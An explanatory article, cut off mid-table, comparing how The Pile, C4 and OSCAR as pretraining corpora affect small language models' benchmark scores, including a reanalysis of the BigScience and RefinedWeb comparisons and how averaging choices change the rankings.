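# How the choice of pretraining corpus (The Pile, C4, OSCAR) changes benchmark scores in small language models

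## What are The Pile, C4 and OSCAR, and how are corpora compared?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers start with an untrained network and run billions of tokens through it. At each position, a training program compares the network's prediction with the token that follows, then adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. Researchers call this stage pretraining and the text the pretraining corpus. Models with up to about 3 billion parameters count as small. BLOOM, a multilingual model that the BigScience research collaboration built in 2022, has 176 billion.

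Two models with the same design can have different abilities if they are pretrained on different text. To measure the effect, researchers train copies of a small model on different corpora and test each copy on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Three openly released corpora appear repeatedly in these experiments: C4 from Google, OSCAR from the French research institute Inria, and The Pile from the research group EleutherAI.

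### How the three corpora came about

The Pile, C4 and OSCAR all draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls the web and publishes monthly snapshots as both raw HTML and extracted plain text. The extracted text comes to about 20 TB a month, but most of it is menus, error messages, repeated boilerplate and gibberish, so anyone training on it has to decide what to remove.

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, threw away a great deal. They built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, to train their model T5, starting from the extracted text of the April 2019 crawl. Their rules are simple enough to list:

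- Keep a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark.
- Delete any line with the word "Javascript", since most such lines are warnings to switch it on.
- Drop a page if it has fewer than five sentences, any word from a public list of obscene words, the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or a curly bracket, which usually means computer code.
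- Drop a page unless a language detector gives it a probability of at least 0.99 of being English.
- Where the same three-sentence span occurs more than once in the whole collection, keep one copy.

After cleaning, C4 held about 750 GB of text. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens in it (their size of 305 GB is for compressed files). The same crawl, filtered only by language, had 1.1 billion documents and 1.4 trillion tokens, so the other cleaning rules kept about a third of the documents but only a ninth of the tokens. Without the filter that uses a list of obscene words, C4 would have 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, so that filter alone removed 8% of the documents and 21% of the tokens.

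OSCAR was built to provide text in many languages. Common Crawl's files carry no language labels, and for most languages other than English, Wikipedia was the only large body of text that was easy to obtain. *Asynchronous Pipeline for Processing Huge Corpora on Medium to Low Resource Infrastructures* (Ortiz Suárez, Sagot and Romary, 2019) describes software that sorts a whole crawl by language on modest hardware. The program discards every line shorter than 100 characters, identifies the language of each remaining line with fastText, a fast classifier that recognises 176 languages, and appends the line to the file for that language. It then removes repeated lines from each file. The November 2018 crawl yielded 6.3 TB of text in 166 languages. Apart from the length rule, there is almost no quality control. The program doesn't check punctuation, require a minimum number of sentences or filter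 by a word list.

OSCAR worked for its intended use. In *A Monolingual Approach to Contextualized Word Embeddings for Mid-Resource Languages*, Ortiz Suárez, Romary and Sagot (2020) trained word representations for Bulgarian, Catalan, Danish, Finnish and Indonesian. Those trained on OSCAR beat those trained on Wikipedia at part-of-speech tagging and parsing. Most corpus comparisons, however, use English benchmarks, which OSCAR's makers did not build it for.

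Sorting by line splits a bilingual page between two files, leaving gaps in both. The 2019 release also shuffled the lines to avoid copyright trouble, so a model trained on the shuffled files cannot learn how one paragraph leads to the next. The OSCAR project's *OSCAR 2019* page directs readers to an unshuffled copy. Abadji and Ortiz Suarez (2021), in *OSCAR News*, announced version 21.09 with new software, information about the source of each text, and no shuffled form. Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, later sorted whole documents instead of lines for version 22.01. An English article on *La Marseillaise* now keeps its French lyrics, which the older software would have sent to the French file.

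That last change also led Abadji and colleagues to release OSCAR 22.01 mostly without deduplication, the removal of repeated text. Deleting every repeated line would have damaged the documents that the new version was meant to preserve. They give the example of a forum thread in which two people post the same reply. The only exception is a separate version of the English part with repeated lines removed.

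| Release | Source crawl | Unit of language sorting | English text | Deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR 2019 (v1) | November 2018 | line | 2.3 TB original, 1.2 TB deduplicated | by line; both forms released |
| OSCAR 21.09 | February 2021 | line | 2.9 TB original, 1.3 TB deduplicated | by line; both forms released |
| OSCAR 22.01 | November/December 2021 | document | 3.2 TB, including metadata | none, except a separate English version |

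About half of the English text in both older OSCAR releases consists of repeated lines. A result for "OSCAR" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which release was used and whether it was the original or deduplicated version.

The Pile starts from a different idea about what a corpus should be. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2020), in *The Pile*, argued that a mixture of many smaller, high-quality sources would teach a model more than a web crawl alone. They assembled 825.18 GiB of mostly English text (about 886 GB) from 22 sources, and gave the ones they considered better a larger share by repeating them. One full pass through The Pile includes English Wikipedia three times, for example, and the biomedical papers of PubMed Central twice. With the repeats, a pass comes to 1,254 GiB. The eight largest components make up 82% of it:

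| Component | Contents | Raw size (GiB) | Passes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | web pages from Common Crawl | 227.12 | 1 | 18.11% |
| PubMed Central | biomedical papers | 90.27 | 2 | 14.40% |
| Books3 | fiction and non-fiction books | 100.96 | 1.5 | 12.07% |
| OpenWebText2 | web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted | 62.77 | 2 | 10.01% |
| ArXiv | research papers, mainly mathematics, physics and computing | 56.21 | 2 | 8.96% |
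| GitHub | source code | 95.16 | 1 | 7.59% |
| FreeLaw | US court opinions | 51.15 | 1.5 | 6.12% |
| Stack Exchange | user questions and answers | 32.20 | 2 | 5.13% |

The remaining fourteen range from patents and film subtitles to emails from the energy company Enron. Common Crawl makes up 28% of The Pile by raw size but 18% by weight, because Pile-CC gets only a single pass. C4 and OSCAR use Common Crawl's ready-made plain text, whereas Gao and colleagues extracted Pile-CC's text from the raw HTML with a tool called jusText, which gave cleaner output. Code makes up more than 7% of The Pile, whereas C4's curly-bracket rule removes nearly all code.

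Corpus sizes from different papers are hard to compare because each team counts differently. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) counted all three corpora with the same software. They found 154 billion tokens in C4, 286 billion in The Pile and 476 billion in the English part of OSCAR 22.01. Dividing these totals by the paper's document counts gives an average of about 420 tokens per document for C4, 1,100 for OSCAR and 1,360 for The Pile. The Pile's longest document, a complete encyclopedia, has 28 million tokens. They also found that more than 60% of The Pile's documents are duplicates, mostly because The Pile deliberately repeats some of its text.

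In July 2026 the OSCAR project offered all its data through the Hugging Face Hub, a public site for models and datasets. Users have to register, and the project also asks them to share their contact details for version 21.09 (*Dataset Card for "oscar"*). For C4, Raffel and colleagues released scripts that rebuild the corpus, but running them costs thousands of dollars in computing. Dodge and colleagues put a finished copy online in 2021, which made C4 practical for outside researchers. For The Pile, Gao and colleagues published the code that builds it. Rebuilding it exactly requires every source to still be available, and one of them, Books3, derives from a private file-sharing site.

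### What a comparison has to hold fixed

A comparison of corpora is controlled when only the corpus differs between the training runs. Comparisons of models already published by different groups are usually not controlled, and the resulting error can be as large as the effect of the corpus. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested EleutherAI's GPT-Neo alongside their own model. Both models have 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on The Pile, but GPT-Neo scored 42.94% on average and the other model 43.46%, a difference of 0.52 percentage points that did not come from the choice of corpus.

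At a minimum, five things have to be the same:

- The number of training tokens, because scores usually rise with more training whatever the text.
- The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer fitted to one corpus packs that corpus into fewer tokens, so an equal token count would then hold more text.
- The architecture, including the number of parameters and layers and the length of passage that the model processes at once.
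- The learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each step changes the parameters, and developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. A model saved halfway through a long run has not had that final phase, and it tends to score worse than one that completed a shorter schedule on the same number of tokens.
- The evaluation code, down to the wording of the prompts and the rule for picking an answer.

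Le Scao and colleagues compared the three corpora by training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 112 billion tokens of each. The learning rate rose to 0.0002 over the first 375 million tokens, then fell along a cosine curve to 0.00001. They used OSCAR v1 and the Allen Institute for AI's copy of C4, and noted that the next OSCAR release was better but came too late for them to use.

A budget of 112 billion tokens is less than one pass through any of the three corpora. For The Pile, it is well under a third of a pass. Gao and colleagues report 0.293 tokens per byte with the GPT-2 tokenizer, so a full weighted pass is nearly 400 billion tokens. That full pass includes Wikipedia three times, but a 112-billion-token run would include the average Wikipedia article less than once. In short runs, then, The Pile's repeats mainly change the proportions of the sources, and very little text recurs.

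One might ask why researchers bother with benchmarks when pretraining already yields a natural measure, the loss, which is lower the better the model predicts text. The trouble is that loss per token depends on how the tokenizer cuts the text. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer bits per byte, which converts the loss to a unit that no tokenizer can change:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss ÷ ln 2

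Here the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. With The Pile's ratio of 0.293 tokens per byte, a loss of 2.5 is about 1.06 bits per byte. Bits per byte provides a common unit, but the score still depends on the text chosen for the test, and a model trained on web pages will look good on web pages. Le Scao and colleagues also point out that better prediction does not always bring better performance on tasks. Benchmarks are meant to address both problems, although the choice of tasks can still favor some training corpora.

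### How a model answers a multiple-choice question

Le Scao and colleagues scored their models with EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, software that runs many benchmarks on any model in a standard way. A small model that has only been pretrained often fails to follow an instruction such as "choose one of these answers". For most multiple-choice tests, the harness therefore places each option after the question and measures the probability the model assigns to it, without having the model write an answer.

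Take the question "Which gas do plants take from the air to make sugar?" with the options "oxygen", "carbon dioxide", "nitrogen" and "helium". For an option a made of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, following a question q, the score is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities:

S(a) = log p(a₁ | q) + log p(a₂ | q, a₁) + …

Suppose a model assigns "oxygen", a single token, a log-probability of −2.9 (a probability of about 5.5%). It assigns "carbon" −3.1 and then "dioxide" −0.1, because hardly anything else can follow "carbon" in this context. The total for "carbon dioxide" is −3.2, or about 4.1%. If the other two gases score even lower, the harness records "oxygen" as the model's answer and marks it wrong.

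Every extra token can only lower the sum S(a), so plain sums favour short options. Length normalisation divides S(a) by the option's length in characters. "Oxygen" has six characters and gets −0.48 per character, while "carbon dioxide" has fourteen, counting the space, and gets −0.23, so the correct option now scores higher even though the model is the same. The correction can also overshoot, because the predictable end of a stock phrase barely lowers the sum but still adds characters. The harness reports both versions for many tasks, as "acc" and "acc_norm", and anyone comparing two corpora has to use the same one for both.

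Some tests are scored differently. For WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test, the harness inserts each candidate into the sentence and compares the probabilities of the words after the blank. For MMLU, it normally includes all four lettered options in the prompt and compares the probabilities of the letters alone. LAMBADA has no options, so the model is right if its most probable continuation is the missing word.

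The prompt may also contain a few solved examples before the question. Testing is called few-shot with these examples and zero-shot without them. The two usually lead to similar conclusions. Le Scao and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.93 between zero-shot and few-shot performance across model sizes in the published GPT-3 results, and used only zero-shot tests in their own study.

### The benchmarks and how to read a score

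Eight benchmarks come up constantly in work on small models.

| Benchmark | Task | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | pick the plausible continuation of a description of an everyday situation | 25% |
| PIQA | pick the better of two ways to reach a practical, physical goal | 50% |
| ARC | school science questions, in an Easy and a Challenge set | about 25% |
| LAMBADA | supply the last word of a passage from a novel | near 0% |
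| SciQ | science questions, usually with a supporting paragraph | 25% |
| WinoGrande | decide which of two names or nouns fits a blank in a sentence | 50% |
| BoolQ | answer a yes-or-no question about a paragraph | 50% |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional | 25% |

A benchmark score means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 50% is respectable for a small model on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%, but no better than guessing on PIQA, where chance is 50%. BoolQ needs a higher baseline, the majority-class score, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a program that always answers "yes" scores about 62%. A model that scores 58% is above chance but has not shown that it can do the task.

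Most studies summarize their results with an aggregate score, the plain average of a model's accuracies over a chosen set of tasks. Le Scao and colleagues averaged over 27 tasks, for which random guessing gives 33.3%. A model that scores 43% is thus about ten points better than guessing, and differences between corpora have to show up within those ten points. Every task counts equally in the average, regardless of how many questions it has or how poorly the models do on it, so including a task on which all models guess shrinks the differences between their aggregate scores.

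## What did the first direct comparison of the three corpora find?

The BigScience collaboration had about a million GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor) for BLOOM, which was too little to test design choices at full size. Le Scao and colleagues instead tested these choices, including the pretraining corpus, on much smaller models. To compare the corpora, they trained one model with 1.3 billion parameters on each corpus for 112 billion tokens.

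They describe this scale as a compromise. The runs had to use little compute, but the models also had to score reliably above random guessing, and the conclusions had to have some chance of holding for a model with more than 100 billion parameters. The design follows OpenAI's GPT-2, and most training settings follow its GPT-3. Each model trained on 112 billion tokens, well over the amount that the scaling rules of the time recommended for its size, so the scores do not come from barely trained models.

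| Corpus | 112 billion tokens | 250 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 42.79 | 43.12 | 43.46 |
| C4 | 42.77 | – | – |
| OSCAR v1 | 41.72 | – | – |

The figures are average zero-shot accuracies in percent, and random guessing would score 33.3. The researchers continued only the run on The Pile, because its early results looked good and they wanted to compare it with published models trained on 300 billion tokens. The corpora can therefore be compared only in the first column.

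### The conclusion and the 0.02 points behind it

Le Scao and colleagues concluded that The Pile produces better zero-shot models, with C4 "a close second" and OSCAR "significantly behind". They report no statistical test of the differences, so "significantly" here means "clearly". They also concluded more generally that a mixture of web crawls and curated, high-quality sources improves zero-shot performance over corpora built from Common Crawl alone. They saw this as confirming what Gao and colleagues had argued when they built The Pile.

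The averages give that finding little support. If curated sources were responsible for the higher scores, C4 should have trailed The Pile by a visible margin, because C4, like OSCAR, is built from Common Crawl alone. The Pile led OSCAR by 1.07 points but led C4 by only 0.02. C4 beat OSCAR by 1.05 points, and those two corpora are both web crawls that were cleaned differently.

Many of The Pile's tokens come from code, court opinions and patents, which help little on English question-answering tests. Matching C4's scores could therefore mean that the rest of The Pile is unusually good, but the comparison can't settle this because the three corpora differ in many ways at once. The result was still useful for BigScience's purpose, since a curated mixture scored no worse on these tests than the better of the two crawls.

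### What goes into the average

The version of Le Scao and colleagues' paper in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) ends with a table of every model's score on every task, so readers can break down the averages by task. The sums, differences and alternative averages below are new calculations from these scores.

The study lists 27 tasks, but the published averages cover 25. One listed task, WNLI, has no row in the results. Another, MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time, has only an F1 score, a measure that is not an accuracy. The remaining 25 tasks each have a plain accuracy, and the mean of those 25 numbers reproduces the published average for all three corpora:

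| Corpus | Sum of 25 accuracies | Mean | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 1,069.7 | 42.79 | 42.79 |
| C4 | 1,069.2 | 42.77 | 42.77 |
| OSCAR v1 | 1,043.1 | 41.72 | 41.72 |

This check also resolves a contradiction in the paper. One row of an appendix table gives OSCAR's average as 42.79, the same as The Pile's, but the main text and other rows of that table give 41.72 for the same model. The individual task scores agree with 41.72, so the 42.79 is a misprint, apparently copied from The Pile's row.

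The random-guessing baseline also needs a small correction, from the 33.3 quoted for the full list to 32.4, the average of the paper's own chance levels over the 25 tasks that count. Random guessing is easy to beat because some answers are much more common than others in several of the tests. The majority-class score is known for seven tasks (MRPC, QQP, PubMedQA, BoolQ, RTE, SST and QNLI). A program that ignored the questions, always giving the most common answer on those seven tasks and guessing on the rest, would average about 35.2, roughly seven points below the three models.

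Equal weighting also gives some single questions great influence, because the tests differ enormously in length. Ecosyste.ms' *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, a copy of the documentation for an older version of the software, gives the number of questions in each. HellaSwag has 10,042. WSC, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, has 104. In a mean of 25 tasks, one question on a test with n questions moves the average by

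100 ÷ (25 × n) = 4 ÷ n points.

One more correct answer raises a model's overall score by 0.0004 points on HellaSwag and by 0.038 on WSC. The Pile's lead over C4 is 0.02 points, so C4 would have come first if its model had answered one more WSC question correctly.

### C4 and The Pile are good at different things

The Pile and C4 models differ by only 0.02 points on average, but some of their scores on individual tasks are far apart. The Pile model is ahead on 14 of the 25 tasks and the C4 model on nine, with two ties. The Pile model's leads add up to 38.0 points and the C4 model's to 37.5. Dividing the 0.5-point difference by 25 gives the published lead of 0.02.

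The eleven largest differences are below. The last column shows how far each task moves The Pile's average relative to C4's.

| Task | Questions | C4 | The Pile | The Pile minus C4 | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 5,153 | 46.9 | 56.9 | +10.0 | +0.40 |
| SST (is a film review positive?) | 872 | 67.6 | 75.3 | +7.7 | +0.31 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 277 | 50.2 | 56.3 | +6.1 | +0.24 |
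| TriviaQA (trivia, no options) | 11,313 | 2.7 | 5.6 | +2.9 | +0.12 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 5,463 | 47.6 | 50.5 | +2.9 | +0.12 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 3,270 | 54.6 | 52.0 | −2.6 | −0.10 |
| WinoGrande (fill in the right noun) | 1,267 | 56.4 | 53.6 | −2.8 | −0.11 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 22.0 | 19.0 | −3.0 | −0.12 |
| PIQA (practical goals) | 1,838 | 73.2 | 69.3 | −3.9 | −0.16 |
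| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 42.2 | 37.4 | −4.8 | −0.19 |
| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 104 | 53.9 | 36.5 | −17.4 | −0.70 |

The clearest trade-off is between LAMBADA and HellaSwag. Both tests are long, and both models have clearly learned something about each. The model trained on The Pile scores ten points higher on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the missing last word of a passage. The model trained on C4 is better at HellaSwag, which involves picking the plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and the table understates this model's advantage.

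The BigScience average uses HellaSwag's plain accuracy ("acc"), which favours short options, as EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* notes. With length normalisation ("acc_norm"), the C4 model scores 55.1 and the Pile model 46.4, a gap of 8.7 points, compared with 4.8 under plain accuracy.

With the same models, tasks and answers, the choice of score changes which corpus ranks first. Nine of the 25 tasks have a normalised score, and using it wherever it exists gives C4 an average of 43.74, The Pile 43.56 and OSCAR 42.47. C4 then leads The Pile by 0.18 points.

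The largest single difference, on WSC, is also the least informative. The model trained on The Pile scored 36.5%, or 38 correct answers out of 104. It has exactly the same score after 250 billion and 300 billion tokens, as does GPT-Neo, another model trained on The Pile. Identical scores are what we would expect if these models gave the same answer to every question. Giving the opposite answer every time would score 63.5%, which is more than C4's 53.9%, so C4's 17-point lead doesn't show that its model understands pronouns. It does show that the C4 model chose the usually wrong answer less often. Its 18 extra correct answers raise its average by 0.70 points, more than The Pile gains from LAMBADA.

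The tie between the two corpora is thus an accident of what Le Scao and colleagues happened to include:

| Way of averaging | The Pile | C4 | OSCAR v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published (25 accuracies) | 42.79 | 42.77 | 41.72 |
| Normalised accuracy where available | 43.56 | 43.74 | 42.47 |
| Without WSC | 43.05 | 42.30 | 41.10 |
| Without LAMBADA | 42.20 | 42.60 | 41.46 |
| With MC-TACO's F1 score added | 43.01 | 42.51 | 41.25 |

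The Pile leads by three-quarters of a point if WSC is left out, but C4 leads by 0.4 points if LAMBADA is left out instead. Adding MC-TACO, which is on the study's task list, would have given The Pile a lead of half a point and made the study's conclusion look much stronger, though one reason to leave it out is that its row mixes F1 with accuracy. A later study with different tasks ranked the two corpora differently.

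OSCAR comes last in all five rows, but its deficit depends on very few tasks.

### Three tasks account for C4's lead over OSCAR

Summed across the 25 tasks, C4's accuracy is 26.1 points higher than OSCAR's. C4 leads by 34.7 points on three of the tasks, while OSCAR leads by 8.6 points on the other 22 combined.

| Task | Majority-class score | C4 | OSCAR v1 | C4 minus OSCAR | Effect on the average |
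|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 55.2 | 57.3 | 43.8 | +13.5 | +0.54 |
| SST | 50.9 | 67.6 | 56.0 | +11.6 | +0.46 |
| MRPC | 68.4 | 68.4 | 58.8 | +9.6 | +0.38 |
| Other 22 tasks | – | – | – | −8.6 | −0.34 |
| All 25 tasks | – | – | – | +26.1 | +1.04 |

(The total is 1.04 here and 1.05 above because the published averages are rounded.)

Of the three, MRPC deserves the closest look because its published scores are detailed enough to reconstruct what the models answered. The model is given pairs of sentences from news stories and has to decide whether the two sentences in each pair mean the same thing. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), who included MRPC in the *GLUE* collection of language tests, reported F1 alongside accuracy because the answers are unbalanced, with 68% of pairs being paraphrases. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) reports that the part of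 the test with public answers has 408 pairs, 68.4% of them in the larger class, which works out to 279 paraphrases and 129 non-paraphrases.

C4's accuracy on MRPC is 68.4%, exactly the score of a program that answers "yes" to every pair. Matching accuracy alone wouldn't prove that the model does this, since a model could reach 279 correct answers in other ways. The F1 score closes most of that gap. It depends on the number of correct "yes" answers (TP), wrong "yes" answers (FP) and wrong "no" answers (FN):

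F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

If the model always answers "yes", it gets all 279 paraphrases right and all 129 other pairs wrong, so

F1 = 558 ÷ (558 + 129) = 0.812.

The C4 and Pile models both have a published accuracy of 68.4% and an F1 of 0.812 on MRPC. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) reports nearly the same F1 for always giving the majority answer, 81.2% and 81.3% on two subsets of MRPC. A model with these scores can have answered "no" on at most two of the 408 examples, so the scores give no sign that either model can recognise a paraphrase.

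What did OSCAR's model do to score 9.6 points less? Its accuracy of 58.8% means 240 correct answers and 168 wrong ones. With an F1 of 0.702, only one division of the answers fits:

| OSCAR's model | Pair is a paraphrase | Pair is not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "yes" | 198 | 87 | 285 |
| Answered "no" | 81 | 42 | 123 |
| Total | 279 | 129 | 408 |

When this model answered "yes", it was right 69.5% of the time (198 out of 285), compared with 68.4% for calling randomly chosen pairs paraphrases. OSCAR's model could hardly tell paraphrases from other pairs either, but it answered "no" 123 times, on a test where "no" is usually wrong. C4's entire advantage on MRPC comes from answering "yes" more often.

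A model can easily become biased toward one answer. If it assigns "yes" a higher probability than "no" whatever the sentences contain, it will always answer "yes", and a slight shift in the two probabilities can then flip a large share of its answers at once. Le Scao and colleagues also trained a multilingual model on OSCAR, which scored 30.2% on MRPC with an F1 of 0.090, meaning that it answered "no" to more than nine pairs in ten. Its score was less than half the C4 model's, but this doesn't show that it was less than half as good at recognising paraphrases.

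The same tendency to answer "yes" can also lower a score. QQP, another paraphrase test, uses question pairs from the website Quora, and 63.2% of the pairs are not paraphrases. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore score 36.8%, and all three models score close to that, between 38.1% and 39.6%. The C4 model scores 68.4% on one paraphrase test and 39.6% on the other, with little evidence on either that it can recognize paraphrases.

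PubMedQA has a similar but milder problem. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built it from medical papers whose titles are questions, such as whether statins given before heart surgery reduce irregular heartbeat afterwards. The model receives the abstract without its conclusion and answers "yes", "no" or "maybe". Of the 1,000 questions with expert answers, 55.2% are answered "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe". One person, also without the conclusion, scored 78.0%.

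C4's 57.3% is therefore 2.1 points better than always answering "yes". OSCAR's 43.8% is better than guessing among three options but 11.4 points worse than always answering "yes". We can't tell from accuracy alone which answers OSCAR's model gave, but it must have answered something else on many questions where "yes" was correct. The test also doesn't seem to measure medical knowledge in models this small. Biomedical papers from PubMed Central make up 14% of The Pile by weight, yet The Pile's model scores 56.3%, a point below C4's.

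If OSCAR's model had answered "yes" to every question on MRPC and PubMedQA, its scores would have risen to 68.4% and 55.2%. C4's lead in the average would then have shrunk from 1.04 points to 0.20, even though OSCAR's model had learned nothing more.

On SST, by contrast, giving the same answer every time can't score far above 50%, because its 872 sentences from film reviews are split almost evenly between positive and negative. The C4 model's 67.6% requires some ability to tell praise from criticism, and the OSCAR model's 56.0% reflects much less of it. C4 therefore has a real advantage over OSCAR in the models as tested, although SST scores are unstable. The Pile model's score falls from 75.3% at 112 billion tokens to 50.1% at 300 billion.

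### What remains without those three tasks

Leaving out PubMedQA, SST and MRPC reverses the published ranking. Over the other 22 tasks, OSCAR averages 40.2, C4 39.8 and The Pile 39.5. Over all 25 tasks, The Pile ranked first and OSCAR last, one point behind C4.

This reversal shows only that the ranking is fragile, since a handful of tasks can change it. It does not make OSCAR the better corpus, because the three tasks were picked after looking at the results, as the ones where C4 did best relative to OSCAR. Removing OSCAR's three largest wins instead, which are RTE, LogiQA (a test of logical reasoning) and QNLI, increases C4's lead from 1.04 points to 1.61.

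Removing the three largest wins on each side gives a fairer comparison. On the remaining 19 tasks, C4 averages 39.87 and OSCAR 39.83. The median of all 25 differences is a C4 lead of 0.2 points, on TriviaQA. The two crawls therefore gave nearly equal scores on a typical task in this collection.

But the models could barely do most of the 25 tasks. At least one of the three models scores more than five points above both random guessing and the best constant answer on only ten of them: ARC Easy, COPA, HellaSwag, LAMBADA, PIQA, RACE, SciQ, SST, TriviaQA and WinoGrande. On the other 15, a difference between corpora may reflect little more than which answer each model tended to give.

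This matters for OSCAR's apparent lead over the 22 tasks. OSCAR wins 11 of them by a combined 20.2 points, and 16.3 of those points come from seven tests: LogiQA, RTE, QNLI, WSC, BoolQ, WiC (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) and MultiRC (reading comprehension). OSCAR's model does not beat both guessing and always giving the same answer by a full point on any of the seven. On RTE, for instance, it scores 53.4%, while always giving the most common answer would score 52.7%. C4's model scores 50.2%, so RTE adds 3.2 points to OSCAR's total even though neither model can do the test.

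The C4 model scores higher on most of the tests that both models can do. With length normalisation, it leads the OSCAR model by 55.1 to 51.5 on HellaSwag, 74.7 to 71.7 on SciQ, 50.3 to 47.8 on ARC Easy and 73.0 to 72.1 on PIQA. These margins are far smaller than those on PubMedQA and MRPC, but they are better evidence about the training text, because a model cannot reach such scores by repeating one answer. The OSCAR model leads by 48.1 to 46.9 on LAMBADA and by two points, or two questions out of a hundred, on COPA, a test of cause and effect.

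## Why did a later study rank the corpora differently?

In the BigScience study, The Pile and C4 tied and OSCAR came last. The following year, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) reported a second controlled comparison, in which C4 came first, one release of OSCAR was close behind, and The Pile was well below both. The team ran the comparison for the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which needed trillions of tokens of text for its Falcon models. Curated sources such as books and papers are slow to collect and limited in supply, so the team wanted to know whether web pages alone would be enough.

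Their own corpus, RefinedWeb, comes entirely from Common Crawl. They even blocked Wikipedia, arXiv, GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sources of The Pile, so that nobody could attribute its results to curated text hidden in the crawl. They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens of each corpus, and models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens. Architecture, training settings and evaluation stayed the same. The scores are average zero-shot accuracies in percent:

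| Corpus | 1B model, 27 billion tokens | 3B model, 60 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 56.2 | 59.8 |
| C4 | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| OSCAR 21.09 | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| RefinedWeb, filtered but not deduplicated | 54.3 | 58.2 |
| The Pile | 53.4 | 57.9 |
| RefinedWeb, neither filtered nor deduplicated | 52.7 | 57.4 |
| OSCAR 22.01 | 52.7 | 55.9 |

Penedo and colleagues concluded that curation "is not a silver bullet" and that well-cleaned web text can match curated text. They noted that The Pile did worse in their study than in the BigScience study, but did not explain why.

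The gap in scores between the two OSCAR releases is larger than the gap between C4 and The Pile at 3 billion parameters, and the same size at 1 billion. Penedo and colleagues suspected that repeated text in OSCAR 22.01 lowered its scores. Abadji and colleagues had published a deduplicated English version of that release, but the experiment used the main version. The 3B model trained on the main version scored slightly below the 1B model trained on RefinedWeb. In the conference version of their paper, Penedo and colleagues estimated that the 3B run used four times as much compute as the 1B run, but multiplying nominal parameters by tokens gives a ratio of nearly seven.

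### What differed between the two studies

The studies have more in common than their results suggest. Daniel Hesslow and Julien Launay worked on both, and Penedo and colleagues took BigScience's evaluation as their model and used the same harness. Four differences could still have changed the ranking:

| | BigScience | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens per parameter | about 86 | about 20 to 27 |
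| Position encoding | learned | ALiBi |
| OSCAR release | v1 (2019) | 21.09, probably, and 22.01 |
| Tasks in the average | 25 | 6 |

Position encoding is how a model keeps track of word order. BigScience's main models learned a separate set of numbers for each position in a passage. ALiBi, a different position encoding, weakens the connection between two tokens the further apart they are. When Le Scao and colleagues switched their OSCAR model to ALiBi, its average score rose from 41.7 to 43.7, a gain about twice the gap between OSCAR and The Pile. But all the models in a corpus comparison use the same encoding, so switching to ALiBi can change the ranking only if it helps models trained on some corpora more than others. Le Scao and colleagues tried ALiBi only on OSCAR, so their results don't show whether it does.

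The OSCAR release could explain why OSCAR moved up, but not why C4 overtook The Pile, since neither the C4 model nor the Pile model was trained on OSCAR. There is also some doubt about which release Penedo and colleagues used. Their tables list "OSCAR-21.09", while their text uses "OSCAR-2019" and cites the paper on the 2019 release.

The statistics in the team's tables fit OSCAR 21.09 better than the 2019 release. The team reports that removing repeated lines shrinks the corpus by about 55%, which matches the drop in 21.09's English text from 2.9 TB to 1.3 TB. In the 2019 release, by the OSCAR project's count, deduplication cut the English text by 48%, from 418 billion words to 216 billion. So the team more likely trained on 21.09, although it could have trained on one release and looked up the statistics of the other.

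Whichever release Penedo and colleagues used, they must have started from its deduplicated form. Their own deduplication removed only 11% of the text, but it would have removed about half of the original form of either release.

### The same models averaged over six tasks

The task set is the easiest difference to test, because Le Scao and colleagues published every model's score on every task. The test only requires averaging the existing BigScience models' accuracies over the six tasks in the RefinedWeb comparison, with no new training. The averages in the rest of this section are new calculations from those scores.

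| Task | C4 | OSCAR v1 | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 42.2 | 40.4 | 37.4 |
| WinoGrande | 56.4 | 56.5 | 53.6 |
| PIQA | 73.2 | 71.6 | 69.3 |
| ARC (mean of Easy and Challenge) | 40.2 | 40.45 | 40.7 |
| BoolQ | 54.6 | 56.6 | 52.0 |
| SciQ | 82.5 | 81.0 | 83.8 |
| Sum | 349.1 | 346.55 | 336.8 |
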